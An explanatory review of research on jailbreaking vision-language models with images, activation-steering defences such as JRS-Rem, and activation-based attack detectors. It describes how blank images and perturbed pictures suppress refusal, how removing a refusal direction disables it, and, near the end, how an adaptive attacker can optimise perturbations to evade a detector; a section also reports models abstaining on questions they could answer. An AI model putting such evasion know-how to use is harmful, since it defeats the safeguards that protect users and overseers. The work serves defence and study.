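A blank image can make a multimodal model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's jailbreak rate by 28 percentage points on HADES, the set of harmful instructions from Li and colleagues. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) start their analysis from this result in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*.

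*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of adding an image to 1,110 harmful requests that make sense without one. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests as text alone, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the original photographs. A blank image was enough to cause almost all of the increase. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts from the internet, a blank image raised the rate only from 12.7% to 23.9%.

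The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested hardly showed this effect. Most research on how images weaken refusal still uses LLaVA-1.5, where the effect is large enough to study.

### The refusal direction

Most explanations build on a finding about text-only chat models. Researchers record the activation vector at the last token of the input, where the model is about to begin its answer, for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

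r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing the component along the vector r from every activation made chat models largely stop refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding r instead made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Later work has complicated this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety policy, the model's limitations or an unclear request. Their directions differ, but steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too often. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety in several languages, reports that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness, at tokens within the request, and another for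 refusal, at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Recognizing harm and refusing are therefore partly separate steps in text-only models, and an image could interfere with either.

### Missing the harm, or failing to act on it

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that the image interferes with the first step. Their hypothesis has four parts:

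1. When a request is typed, the language model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. Adding an image moves the activations towards the region where harmless typed requests lie.
3. The model refuses only if the activation is on the harmful side.
4. A harmful request with an image therefore passes for a harmless one, and the model answers it.

To test this, the researchers compared requests paired with pictures to the same requests paired with captions. A linear probe distinguished harmful from harmless captioned inputs with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. A probe trained and tested on the inputs with pictures reached only about 65%. When they applied the caption probe to the inputs with pictures, it labelled about 95% of the harmless ones as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Groups of requests that had moved further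 towards the safe side had higher jailbreak rates.

The captions may have made the comparison uneven. The request was in the model's input when it wrote them, so it could state a harm that the picture only suggested.

Wei and colleagues object that the harm in such data is often only in the picture. Researchers have to reword the request to remove it from the text, and the new wording may itself cause the jailbreak. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to recognise from a picture. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harmful words in the request, and they propose a different account:

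1. A harmful request that the model answers still produces different activations from a harmless request.
2. It also produces different activations from a harmful request that the model refuses.
3. Adding an image moves a request from the refused region to the answered one, without moving it in among the harmless requests.
4. The model has therefore registered the harm but does not refuse.

In three models, the researchers' probes distinguished almost perfectly between harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered, in the middle and late layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings, which the researchers take as a further sign that the model had recognised the harm.

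The two hypotheses differ most directly on whether answered harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model. The evidence on this is weaker than the probes' accuracy suggests. The harmful requests came from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, with generated pictures and images of written words, while the harmless ones came from a training set of ordinary questions about images, so a probe could distinguish the two by topic, wording or picture style. The difference between refused and answered requests is even less informative, because the last token's activation must differ if the model is about to begin its reply with different words.

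The warnings are ambiguous too. Wei and colleagues searched for phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical", but also for "please note that", which is common in harmless answers. Even a genuine warning may come too late to show what the model had detected when it began to answer. In one of their examples, the model gives numbered steps for breaking into a device and only then adds that hacking is illegal, so the warning may have been triggered by those steps rather than by the request.

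Both accounts may be right about different requests. The language model can detect a harm named in the text without the image, but it may miss one shown only in the picture.

### Measuring the shift

An image changes the activations in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with refusal. Wei and colleagues isolate the part that does. Let h(x) be a layer's last-token activation for a request with an image, and h(x′) the activation for the same request without it. The image-induced shift is

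Δh = h(x) − h(x′)

They then average the activations of 50 harmful requests that the model answered and 50 that it refused, all with images. The jailbreak direction d has length 1 and points from the refused average to the answered one:

d = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖

The jailbreak-related shift is the amount of Δh that lies along d:

s = Δh · d

Suppose activations have only two entries, d is (0.6, 0.8) and an image shifts the activation by (2, 1). Then s = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The part of the shift along d is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves a remainder of (0.8, −0.6) at right angles to d.

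On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the jailbreak-related shift was larger for harmful requests that the model answered than for those it refused, and it was close to zero for harmless requests. Covering harmful pictures with more noise reduced both the shift and the jailbreak rate. Of the five pictures tested with each request, those with higher CLIP similarity to the request produced larger shifts and more jailbreaks.

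### Subtracting it

Their defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts the part of the shift along d as the model begins its answer:

ĥ = h(x) − s d, if s / ‖Δh‖ > 0.2

The ratio on the right is the cosine similarity between the shift and d. In the example it is 2/√5, or about 0.89, so the defence acts. If the activation without the image was (1, 3), the image moves it to (3, 4) and the defence moves it to (1.8, 2.4). Along d, these three points are at 3, 5 and 3. The defence thus restores the activation's value along d to what it was without the image, but leaves the rest of the image's effect in place.

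Subtracting half of the shift lowered LLaVA's jailbreak rate on HADES from 84.9% to 46.2%, and subtracting all of it lowered the rate to 12.4%. An equally large change in a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. Adding a typical jailbreak-related shift to requests that the model had refused made it answer 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% after a random change of the same size. This is good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it does not show whether the model detected the harm.

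Two earlier defences also edit activations. CMRM, from Liu, Shang and colleagues, estimates the effect of having any image by comparing the request alone with the request and a blank image. It then removes that effect:

ĥ = h(request, image) + h(request) − h(request, blank image)

ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, removes the part of the image-induced shift that runs from harmful typed requests towards harmless ones. The two defences therefore roughly correspond to the two hypotheses, since JRS-Rem corrects a shift from refusing to answering and ShiftDC corrects a shift from harmful to harmless.

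Wei and colleagues compared all three with two methods that don't need access to activations. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and ECSO replaces the picture with a caption. The table shows percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns are jailbreak rates with images that combine a generated picture and a written keyword, and the last is accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

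| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 64.0 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 57.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 64.1 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 45.2 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 64.0 |

JRS-Rem does best on all three sets of requests without reducing accuracy. Its direction came from HADES, but a direction computed from RedTeam2K worked about as well. Its advantage over ShiftDC gives some support to the second hypothesis, at least for requests that name the harm.

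CMRM's poor results are harder to trust. Liu, Shang and colleagues reported that it cut LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers on their own requests from 61.5% to 3.2%. They also reported that it lowered accuracy on ScienceQA by about two points, whereas Wei and colleagues measured a loss of 19 points. The formulas in the CMRM paper are inconsistent about the sign of the correction, so the method would be easy to implement incorrectly.

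JRS-Rem was less effective on LLaVA when only the picture showed the harm. The jailbreak rate on that version of HADES fell from 67.0% to 35.3%. This is consistent with LLaVA sometimes failing to recognise harmful pictures, because restoring refusal does not help when the model has missed the harm. However, the same rate fell below 10% on the two other models in the main tests.

The defence had much less room to improve safety on recent models. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.4% of the HADES requests without the defence and 0.9% with it, and the defence lowered the model's accuracy on ScienceQA by 1.5 points.

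Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The attacker optimised a patch covering the top quarter of the image and tried to keep the shift below the threshold at which JRS-Rem acts. This attack succeeded in at most 14% of cases, compared with 12% for an ordinary patch designed without regard to the defence. But the test was not very demanding. On the undefended model, the ordinary patch succeeded in 79% of cases, less than the 84.9% for HADES images without any patch. The results are therefore little evidence of how the defence would hold up against a strong attack.

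### An audit of five methods

In July 2026, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared five candidates on five open models, at three layers of each. They used only requests that the model refused without an image. The candidates were to

- subtract the average shift that harmless images cause;
- subtract a direction computed from typed requests that the model refused or answered;
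- subtract the difference between the average shifts for jailbreak images and harmless images;
- tell the model emphatically, in the prompt, to ignore the image;
- subtract a random direction, as a control.

The subtracted vectors all had the same length for a given request, so any difference in the results had to come from their directions.

Jailbreak images reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate to 16%. Subtracting the average image shift at layer 16 raised it to 62%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 16%. The average shift did significantly better than the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

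The size of the gain is much less certain. Two other runs at the same layer and strength gave refusal rates of 35% and 33%. Yin and colleagues attribute the 35% rate to the evaluation including requests they had also used to compute the direction, but that overlap would be more likely to raise the rate than to lower it.

The scoring method matters even more. These rates come from searching for typical refusal phrases at the start of each answer. When a separate language model judged the answers, the average gain over the 15 combinations fell from 41 percentage points to 8. Before any defence, the judge counted 81–95% of the answers as refusals, compared with 11–32% for the phrase search, and the two methods agreed on only 43% of individual answers. Either the judge counted too many answers as refusals or many of the supposed jailbreaks had never produced real help. The random direction produced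 no gain under either method, so the effect seems to be real.

The next table compares the five candidates, again using the phrase search. It gives averages over all 15 combinations, in percentage points.

| Method | Refusals gained | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Average image shift | 21.9 | 0.1 |
| Direction from typed requests | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Jailbreak shift minus harmless shift | 25.9 | 0.6 |
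| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 | 1.4 |
| Random direction | −1.0 | 0.7 |

No method worked best on every model. The instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate by 29 to 34 points but LLaVA-1.5-7B's by only 6 to 9. The difference between the two image shifts worked best on Qwen2-VL-2B, while the average image shift and the instruction both worked well on Pixtral-12B. The directions also did not transfer between models. The directions for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost perpendicular, and using one model's direction on the other did not restore any refusals.

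The instruction worked even though the models do not seem to have obeyed it. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 73.5% of a set of questions about images both with and without the instruction, but only 26.5% when it had no image. The instruction may simply have made the model more cautious about harmful requests. It does not require access to the model's activations, so it is the only candidate that a customer of a commercial model could use.

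In all 30 of the audit's accuracy tests, the average image shift and the direction from typed requests produced the same score. The two directions are clearly different, so one column of scores is probably a mistake. Yin and colleagues also call two of their candidates "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like", but neither matches the published method it is named after. Their CMRM-like candidate is the direction from typed requests, whereas CMRM removes the effect of a blank image and is closer to their average image shift. The audit therefore cannot be used to rank the original defences. It also did not test an attacker who adapts to the candidates.

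### One direction or two

Yin and colleagues found that harmless and jailbreak images push the activations in nearly the same direction. The two average shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and of at least 0.75 everywhere else. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no jailbreak-related shift for harmless inputs and a large one for successful jailbreaks.

The results are compatible because Yin and colleagues compare whole shifts, whereas Wei and colleagues measure only the component along the jailbreak direction. Suppose each shift has two components, the first for the presence of an image and the second along the jailbreak direction. A harmless image causes a shift of (10, 1) and a jailbreak image causes one of (10, 4). The cosine similarity of the two shifts is 0.96, but the jailbreak component is four times as large in the second. Dividing each jailbreak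 component by the length of its shift gives 0.10 and 0.37, which fall on either side of the threshold that JRS-Rem uses.

The two groups also define a harmless input differently. Yin and colleagues pair the same harmful requests with harmless images, while Wei and colleagues use harmless questions. The effect of blank images suggests that a harmful request with a harmless photograph may well have a sizeable jailbreak-related shift.

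Yin and colleagues conclude that jailbreak images differ from harmless ones mainly in how far they push the model's activations along the shared direction, but their probe results suggest otherwise. Position along that direction ranked a jailbreak image above a harmless one only about 66% of the time. A probe that used the whole activation did so about 99% of the time, even after the researchers removed the shared direction. Most of the information distinguishing the two kinds of image must therefore lie outside that direction. Subtracting the shared direction can still restore refusals because that direction partly overlaps with the one from refusing typed requests to answering them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35.

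### Where a safety verdict forms

Editing activations shows what can change a refusal, but not how the model gets from the picture to a decision. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues traced this in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (October 2026), using pairs of inputs that differed in one detail. In one pair, the user asks whether they can serve a food to someone with a peanut allergy, and the picture shows either a safe food or an unsafe one. Three models classified each combination of picture and question as safe or unsafe.

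The researchers copied activations from the safe run into the unsafe run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the verdict moved. If P is the model's probability of answering "safe", the recovery is

R = (P_copied − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

If P is 0.9 for the safe picture, 0.1 for the unsafe one and 0.5 after the copying, R is 0.5.

In the early layers of the language model, copying the image tokens for the changed part of the picture moved the verdict substantially. This effect faded in later layers, where copying the final token of the input moved the verdict instead. Average recovery from the final token first exceeded half at layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and 26 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B. In InternVL3-8B, it jumped from 7% to 53% within a single layer. Evidence from the picture thus seems to stay at the image tokens for at least the first half of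 the language model before it determines the verdict at the final token.

By that stage, a linear readout of the final token predicted the model's own verdict better than it predicted the correct label. It ranked an input with one verdict above an input with the other at least 94% of the time, but for the correct labels this figure levelled off at 75–82%. A clear internal verdict can therefore be wrong, which matters for any defence that relies on the model's own assessment of a request.

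The models were often wrong. Of the 60 pairs with different pictures, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma each judged both members correctly in 25, and InternVL3 did so in 15. This supports the hypothesis of missed harm for cases where the danger depends on the picture. The evidence is limited because the dataset is small and classifying an input is different from refusing a request. The researchers also traced activations only for pairs that a model had judged correctly, so they did not show where the mistakes arise.

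### Refusing despite seeing

Models can also recognise what a picture shows and still decline to describe it. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain. On VQA-v2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B always answered without the instruction but abstained 32% of the time with it.

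To test whether the image still mattered when a model abstained, the researchers corrupted the image and measured how much the score of the response's first word changed. The score remained sensitive to the image in all three models. This shows that the image influences whether a model abstains, but not that the model has the correct answer available.

In a second, more direct test of this, Gupta and Chakraborty computed a refusal direction from abstentions and answers, then subtracted it from the activations. Qwen3-VL's abstentions on VQA-v2 fell from 32% to 9%, while correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%. Most of the additional answers were therefore right, so the model had apparently been abstaining on many questions it could answer.

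The results were worse on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. Abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, while correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong answers by 30. The answers that replaced abstentions were no better than guesses, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty.

Subtracting the direction in late layers had the largest effect. This fits the late verdicts that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues observed, and the audit's finding that edits to later layers restored more refusals. But declining to guess about a photograph differs from refusing to help with a crime, and the two may depend on different directions. The study shows that recognition and refusal can occur one without the other in multimodal models, but it doesn't show that this happens in jailbreaks.

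### The encoder's share of the failure

The blank image is the clearest case in which the failure lies in how the language model responds to a sequence containing image tokens, rather than in the encoder. The picture contains nothing to misread, and the harmful words reach the language model as text. The defences support this explanation, since they restore refusals by editing the language model's activations while the encoder's output stays the same.

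Training can also change how the language model responds to images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places activations on a scale from harmless typed requests to harmful ones. In two models, safety fine-tuning moved harmful requests with images towards the harmful end, where the model refuses, while harmless control requests stayed near the other end. Developers of recent models have plausibly reduced the blank-image effect through training, but those models also have newer encoders, and none of these experiments separates the effects of the two changes.

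The encoder could matter more when the danger is visible only in the picture. If the encoder does not clearly represent the colour of a traffic light or the presence of peanuts, changing the refusal direction cannot supply that information. If the detail reaches the language model and the model still misjudges the danger, it has failed to connect the detail with the question. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced only the language model, so either failure could explain the pairs that their models misjudged.

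## Detecting attacks from internal activations

An operator who cannot prevent an attack may still be able to detect it from the model's activations, because an image that changes the answer must change some of them. A detector can look for perturbed images, regardless of the question asked about them, or for harmful requests, however the user conveys them.

A detector trained to recognize perturbed images can miss harmful requests, and one trained to recognize harmful requests can miss perturbed images. If an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog so that its embedding matches a panda's, and the user asks what the animal is, the request is harmless even though the image is an attack. FigStep uses pictures of written text to make harmful requests without any perturbation. Only jailbreaks that use a perturbed image combine a perturbation with a harmful request, so either kind of detector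 could catch them.

### Counting suspicious features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for perturbed images. Its developers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at nine points in the encoder, projector and language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each SAE has 32,768 features, with at most 64 active at a time. They avoided the newer Qwen3-VL because image features enter its language model at several layers, which would have made it harder to tell where the signal comes from.

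With the SAEs in place, building the detector takes five steps:

1. Run 800 clean images and 100 attacked images through the model with the request "Describe this image."
2. Score every SAE feature on every image, according to how strongly and how widely it is active.
3. Subtract each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones, and keep the 256 features with the largest difference.
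4. For any new image, count how many of the 256 are active at each image token, and average the counts.
5. Apply step 4 to another 100 clean images and set the threshold so that 2% of them exceed it.

The detector then flags any image whose average count is above the threshold. The score in step 2, for a feature with activation aₜ at image token t, is

(max over t of aₜ) · log(1 + number of tokens where aₜ > 0)

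A feature that reaches 3 at a single token scores 3 × log 2, or about 2.1. One that reaches only 1 but is active at 100 tokens scores log 101, or about 4.6. The logarithm keeps widespread features from dominating strong local ones.

Step 5 needs no attacked images, which helps because an operator can collect clean images but does not know what the next attack will look like. Step 3 does need attacked images, but in one test 10 were enough for an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of about 80%.

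The SAEs' reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and attacked images. The developers had tried it as an even simpler detector that would need no attacked images, since SAEs trained on ordinary pictures might reconstruct the activations of attacked ones less accurately. The SAE evidently has features for whatever a perturbation adds, which fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations use patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. An attack changes which features are active, and finding those features requires examples of attacks.

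### New kinds of image and new attacks

The developers tested SAEgis on two sets of natural photographs (NIPS17 and LLaVA) and one set of medical images. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The attacks were M-Attack, FOA-Attack and the older SSA-CWA, all of which perturb the picture to change its embedding.

One of the two comparison methods, a detector without an SAE, averages a layer's activations for an image and checks whether the result is closer to the typical clean image or the typical attacked one. The other, *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), uses the language model's attention. The table gives average precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags) as percentages. "New domain" means that the developers built the detector on medical images and tested it on natural photographs, or the reverse.

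| Detector | Precision, same domain | Recall, same domain | Precision, new domain | Recall, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations, projector | 98.3 | 88.4 | 67.8 | 92.5 |
| Average activations, three layers | 97.6 | 98.6 | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| PIP | 97.8 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 70.4 |
| SAEgis, projector | 98.1 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 85.3 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 96.2 |

The three-layer versions combine the projector with the encoder's first layer and a deeper one. The SAE does no better than plain activations on familiar kinds of image, but it helps when the kind of image changes. A three-layer detector built from average activations of medical images flagged at least 95 of 100 clean LLaVA photographs when the attack was M-Attack or FOA-Attack. A badly placed threshold may explain part of this failure, since a detector that flags every image could still score attacked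 images higher than clean ones.

SAEgis also exceeds its 2% target for false alarms on new kinds of image. The published precision and recall imply that the three-layer version flagged about 8% of clean images on average in the new-domain tests, and 22% in the worst case. An operator could reset the threshold using clean images from its own service. That would help where all the counts have shifted up or down together, but not where clean and attacked images have similar counts.

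The next table shows the effect of changing the attack instead, measured as recall on M-Attack in per cent. For the last three columns, the developers selected the features using only SSA-CWA.

| Images | Projector, features from M-Attack | Projector | First encoder layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | 95 | 35 | 91 | 99 |
| LLaVA | 86 | 58 | 98 | 99 |
| Medical | 79 | 30 | 83 | 90 |

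The projector version missed up to 70% of the attacks, while the first encoder layer performed well. This may be because the first layer responds to fine texture, which different attacks disturb in similar ways. The projector's activations depend more on what the picture seems to show, which different attacks change in different ways. SSA-CWA shared many of the selected features with the newer attacks in the first layer and fewer in later layers, which supports this explanation. Even so, adding the projector to the first layer raised recall on the medical images from 83% to 90%.

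M-Attack and FOA-Attack activated almost the same features, so the test effectively measures transfer from one older attack to one newer family. The SAEgis paper also has no results for visible patches or for images optimised to jailbreak a model, which might activate different features.

### Attention maps and regenerated images

PIP asks the model an irrelevant yes-or-no question about every image, such as "Is there a clock?" It ignores the answer and records the attention from the answer's first word to each image token, at every layer of the language model. Keeping only the strongest head in each layer gives 1,024 numbers for InstructBLIP, which has 32 layers and represents an image as 32 tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these numbers for 5,000 clean images and 5,000 attacked versions of them.

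The classifier detected 96.5% of new attacks of the kind it had trained on, which target the language model's output, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also detected every attack that targeted the encoder's embeddings, but with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Requiring alarms on at least two of three different questions cut that rate to about 1% without missing any attacks. Recall was lower for small perturbations, falling to 83% at a budget of 4/255 and 38% at 2/255.

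*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks a model's description of an image without using the model's activations. An image generator draws a new picture from the description, and the method compares the embeddings of the two pictures. If the model has described a dog as a panda, the new picture shows a panda and the similarity is low. The similarity would also be low if the model had made the same mistake without an attack.

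MirrorCheck depends on how well the model describes clean images. With BLIP-2 and one setting of the detector, the average similarity was 0.66 for clean images and 0.38 for attacked ones. With MiniGPT-4, the averages were closer, at 0.56 and 0.48, so attacks were harder to detect. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the detector reached 94–99% for BLIP-2 but only 67% for MiniGPT-4. MirrorCheck is also slow. The full procedure took about 15 seconds per image on one graphics processor, although a faster setting took 1.2 seconds and was somewhat less accurate.

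### Signs of a harmful request

HiddenDetect looks for harmful requests and doesn't check whether the image is perturbed. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, started from the words that models tend to use when they refuse. They made a vector r with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for tokens such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately" and to 0 for the rest. At each layer, the method takes the activation h of the last input token, multiplies it by the matrix W that the model normally uses to choose its next word, and computes

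F = cos(W h, r)

HiddenDetect computes a score F at each layer, which is high if the model would lean towards refusal words when made to answer from that layer. It uses six harmful and six harmless examples to find the layers where F best separates the two. In LLaVA-1.6-7B these were layers 16 to 29. HiddenDetect then combines F over the chosen layers and flags the request if the total is high.

Jiang and colleagues found that F was weaker for jailbreak requests than for direct ones and peaked in later layers, especially when the request came with a generated picture. A request that the model answers can therefore still produce a refusal signal in the middle layers. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' view that models sometimes recognize harm without acting on it. However, the word list mixes recognizing harm with refusing, since "illegal" and "dangerous" describe harm while "sorry" belongs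 to a refusal.

Jiang and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5. On LLaVA-1.6, HiddenDetect scored 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep's images. For both, the harmless inputs came from a general test of visual abilities and probably looked quite unlike the attacks. HiddenDetect scored 0.868 on XSTest, a set of text requests that tests whether a model refuses too readily.

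Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, developed LoD, a detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks. They first trained a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that a request is unsafe, using 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless questions, each with a matching generated picture. For each input, the accurate probes give a short list of probabilities. They then trained a small network on harmless inputs only to compress and rebuild this list. LoD flags an input if the network rebuilds its list badly.

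Reconstruction error helps LoD detect attacks, although it did not help SAEgis. LoD's network was trained to reconstruct only the layer-by-layer pattern of harmless requests, whereas SAEgis's SAEs can represent almost anything an image might contain.

Liang and colleagues compared the detectors on five existing attacks. MML, JOOD and HADES mainly change how the request appears, while UMK and the 2023 attack by Qi and colleagues use perturbed images. The table gives AUROC.

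| Model and detector | MML | JOOD | HADES | Qi and colleagues | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MirrorCheck | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| LLaVA, HiddenDetect | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA, LoD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MirrorCheck | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, LoD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

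MirrorCheck performed close to chance on most of the attacks that change the request, as expected, because models describe those pictures correctly. It did well on one perturbation attack with LLaVA but not with Qwen2.5-VL, so it doesn't always flag perturbed images. HiddenDetect failed on MML with both models, scoring below 0.5, which means it rated the attacks as less suspicious than harmless inputs.

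LoD's near-perfect scores deserve some caution. Its probes learned to distinguish requests for help with crimes from short questions about everyday scenes, such as whether a vehicle is large. The two groups differ in topic and wording as well as harm. LoD might also classify a harmless request for a story or computer code as unusual, so a more varied set of harmless inputs would be a harder test. Newer work also supports detecting attacks from internal activations. Gan et al. (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, trained a detector on selected neurons across layers and report high detection rates on kinds of attack absent from its training data. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, conclude that simple statistics of a model's internal representations are enough to detect jailbreaks.

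All these detectors depend on what the model has recognised, so they may miss a harmful request if the model has not recognised the danger in the picture.

### When attacks are rare

Most of these tests contain as many attacks as clean images, whereas a public service would probably receive far fewer attacks. If p is the share of images that are attacks, r the recall and f the share of clean images that cause false alarms, then the share of alarms that are real is

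r p / ( r p + f (1 − p) )

Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 90% of attacks and 2% of clean images. In a million images, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 19,998 of the 999,900 clean images. Of its 20,088 alarms, about 0.45% are real attacks.

PIP's results show the same effect on a smaller scale. Its precision in detecting attacks on the encoder was 91% with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. With ten clean images for every attacked one, the same detector's precision fell to 50%.

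Better recall would hardly help, because even if the detector in the example found every attack, only 0.5% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real at 90% recall, it could flag at most about one in 11,000 clean images. Confirming a rate that low would take tens of thousands of clean images, while SAEgis uses 100 to set its threshold.

How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If the service refuses every flagged image, it rejects 2% of ordinary uploads to stop a few attacks. If an alarm only triggers a slower check, such as regenerating the image, that check runs on just 2% of uploads. A second detector with the same error rates would leave 81 real alarms and about 400 false ones, so 17% would be real. This optimistically assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes, but both detectors may well flag the same unusual but innocent image.

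A service can also look for repeated alarms from one account, since a jailbreaker may need many attempts. But someone who uploads medical images all day could repeatedly set off a detector built on holiday photographs. And if an attacker plants a single image on a web page for other people's agents to find, there may be no suspicious account.

### Suppressing a feature after an alarm

A system can also respond to an alarm by changing the model's activations. In October 2026, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues tried this in *Detect and Suppress* on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. The attack was a visible patch, optimised to make the robot move wrongly. In a simulator, the researchers switched the patch on and off and looked for the SAE feature that most consistently tracked its presence. They also trained a linear probe to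 detect the patch from the model's activations.

When the probe raises an alarm, the defence subtracts part of the feature from the activations of all the input tokens:

h′ = h − λ z d

Here z is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and λ sets how much of the feature to remove. λ worked best at only 0.2 to 0.3. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the robot model π0.5 completed. Each interval is 10 camera frames long.

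| Patch | No defence | Suppression after an alarm | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| Visible in 3 intervals | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 |
| Visible in 10 intervals | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| Always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

Constantly suppressing the feature did considerable damage when there was no attack, so the feature must also contribute to the robot's normal behaviour. The probe largely avoids this damage. It detected the patch in 82–85% of the frames that contained it and gave false alarms in less than 1% of the others.

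The benefit under attack is small. Most figures come from 500 runs, so two of them could differ by up to about six points by chance. Only the increase from 26.0% to 32.4% is larger than that, and replacing the probe with a perfect detector gave 29.2%. On a second model, SmolVLA, the gains were 1 to 1.5 points, and the success rate without an attack fell from 41.4% to 36.6%.

The defence did much better against a different patch, a plain picture of a robot gripper. When the picture was visible in 10 intervals, the defence raised success from 4.4% to 33.6%. A separate probe trained for this patch detected it every time but gave false alarms in 9% of frames in a separate test. Each probe is fairly specific to its own patch. The one trained on the optimised patch flagged every patch of random noise but only 6% of white patches and 2% of black ones.

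When the optimised patch stayed visible throughout a run, suppression did not help even with perfect detection. An attacker who can leave a patch in front of the camera could therefore defeat this defence without knowing how it works.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Nearly all the attacks in these tests come from people who had no reason to hide from the detector. An adaptive attacker has one more goal. Besides making the attack work, they want to keep the detector's score low, so they look for a perturbation δ that minimises

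L_attack(x + δ) + λ · L_detect(x + δ)

The second term measures how strongly the image triggers the detector, and λ sets its weight. Against SAEgis, for example, this term could be the total activation of the 256 selected features. An attacker with white-box access could compute the gradient by backpropagating through the SAE and the encoder.

Detectors should be tested against attacks designed to evade them, because success against existing attacks tells us little about how they would do against these new ones. Fares and colleagues recount that attackers with white-box access have repeatedly got past image-classifier defences that worked against ordinary attacks. Some of those defences had only made gradients hard to compute, and attackers found ways round this.

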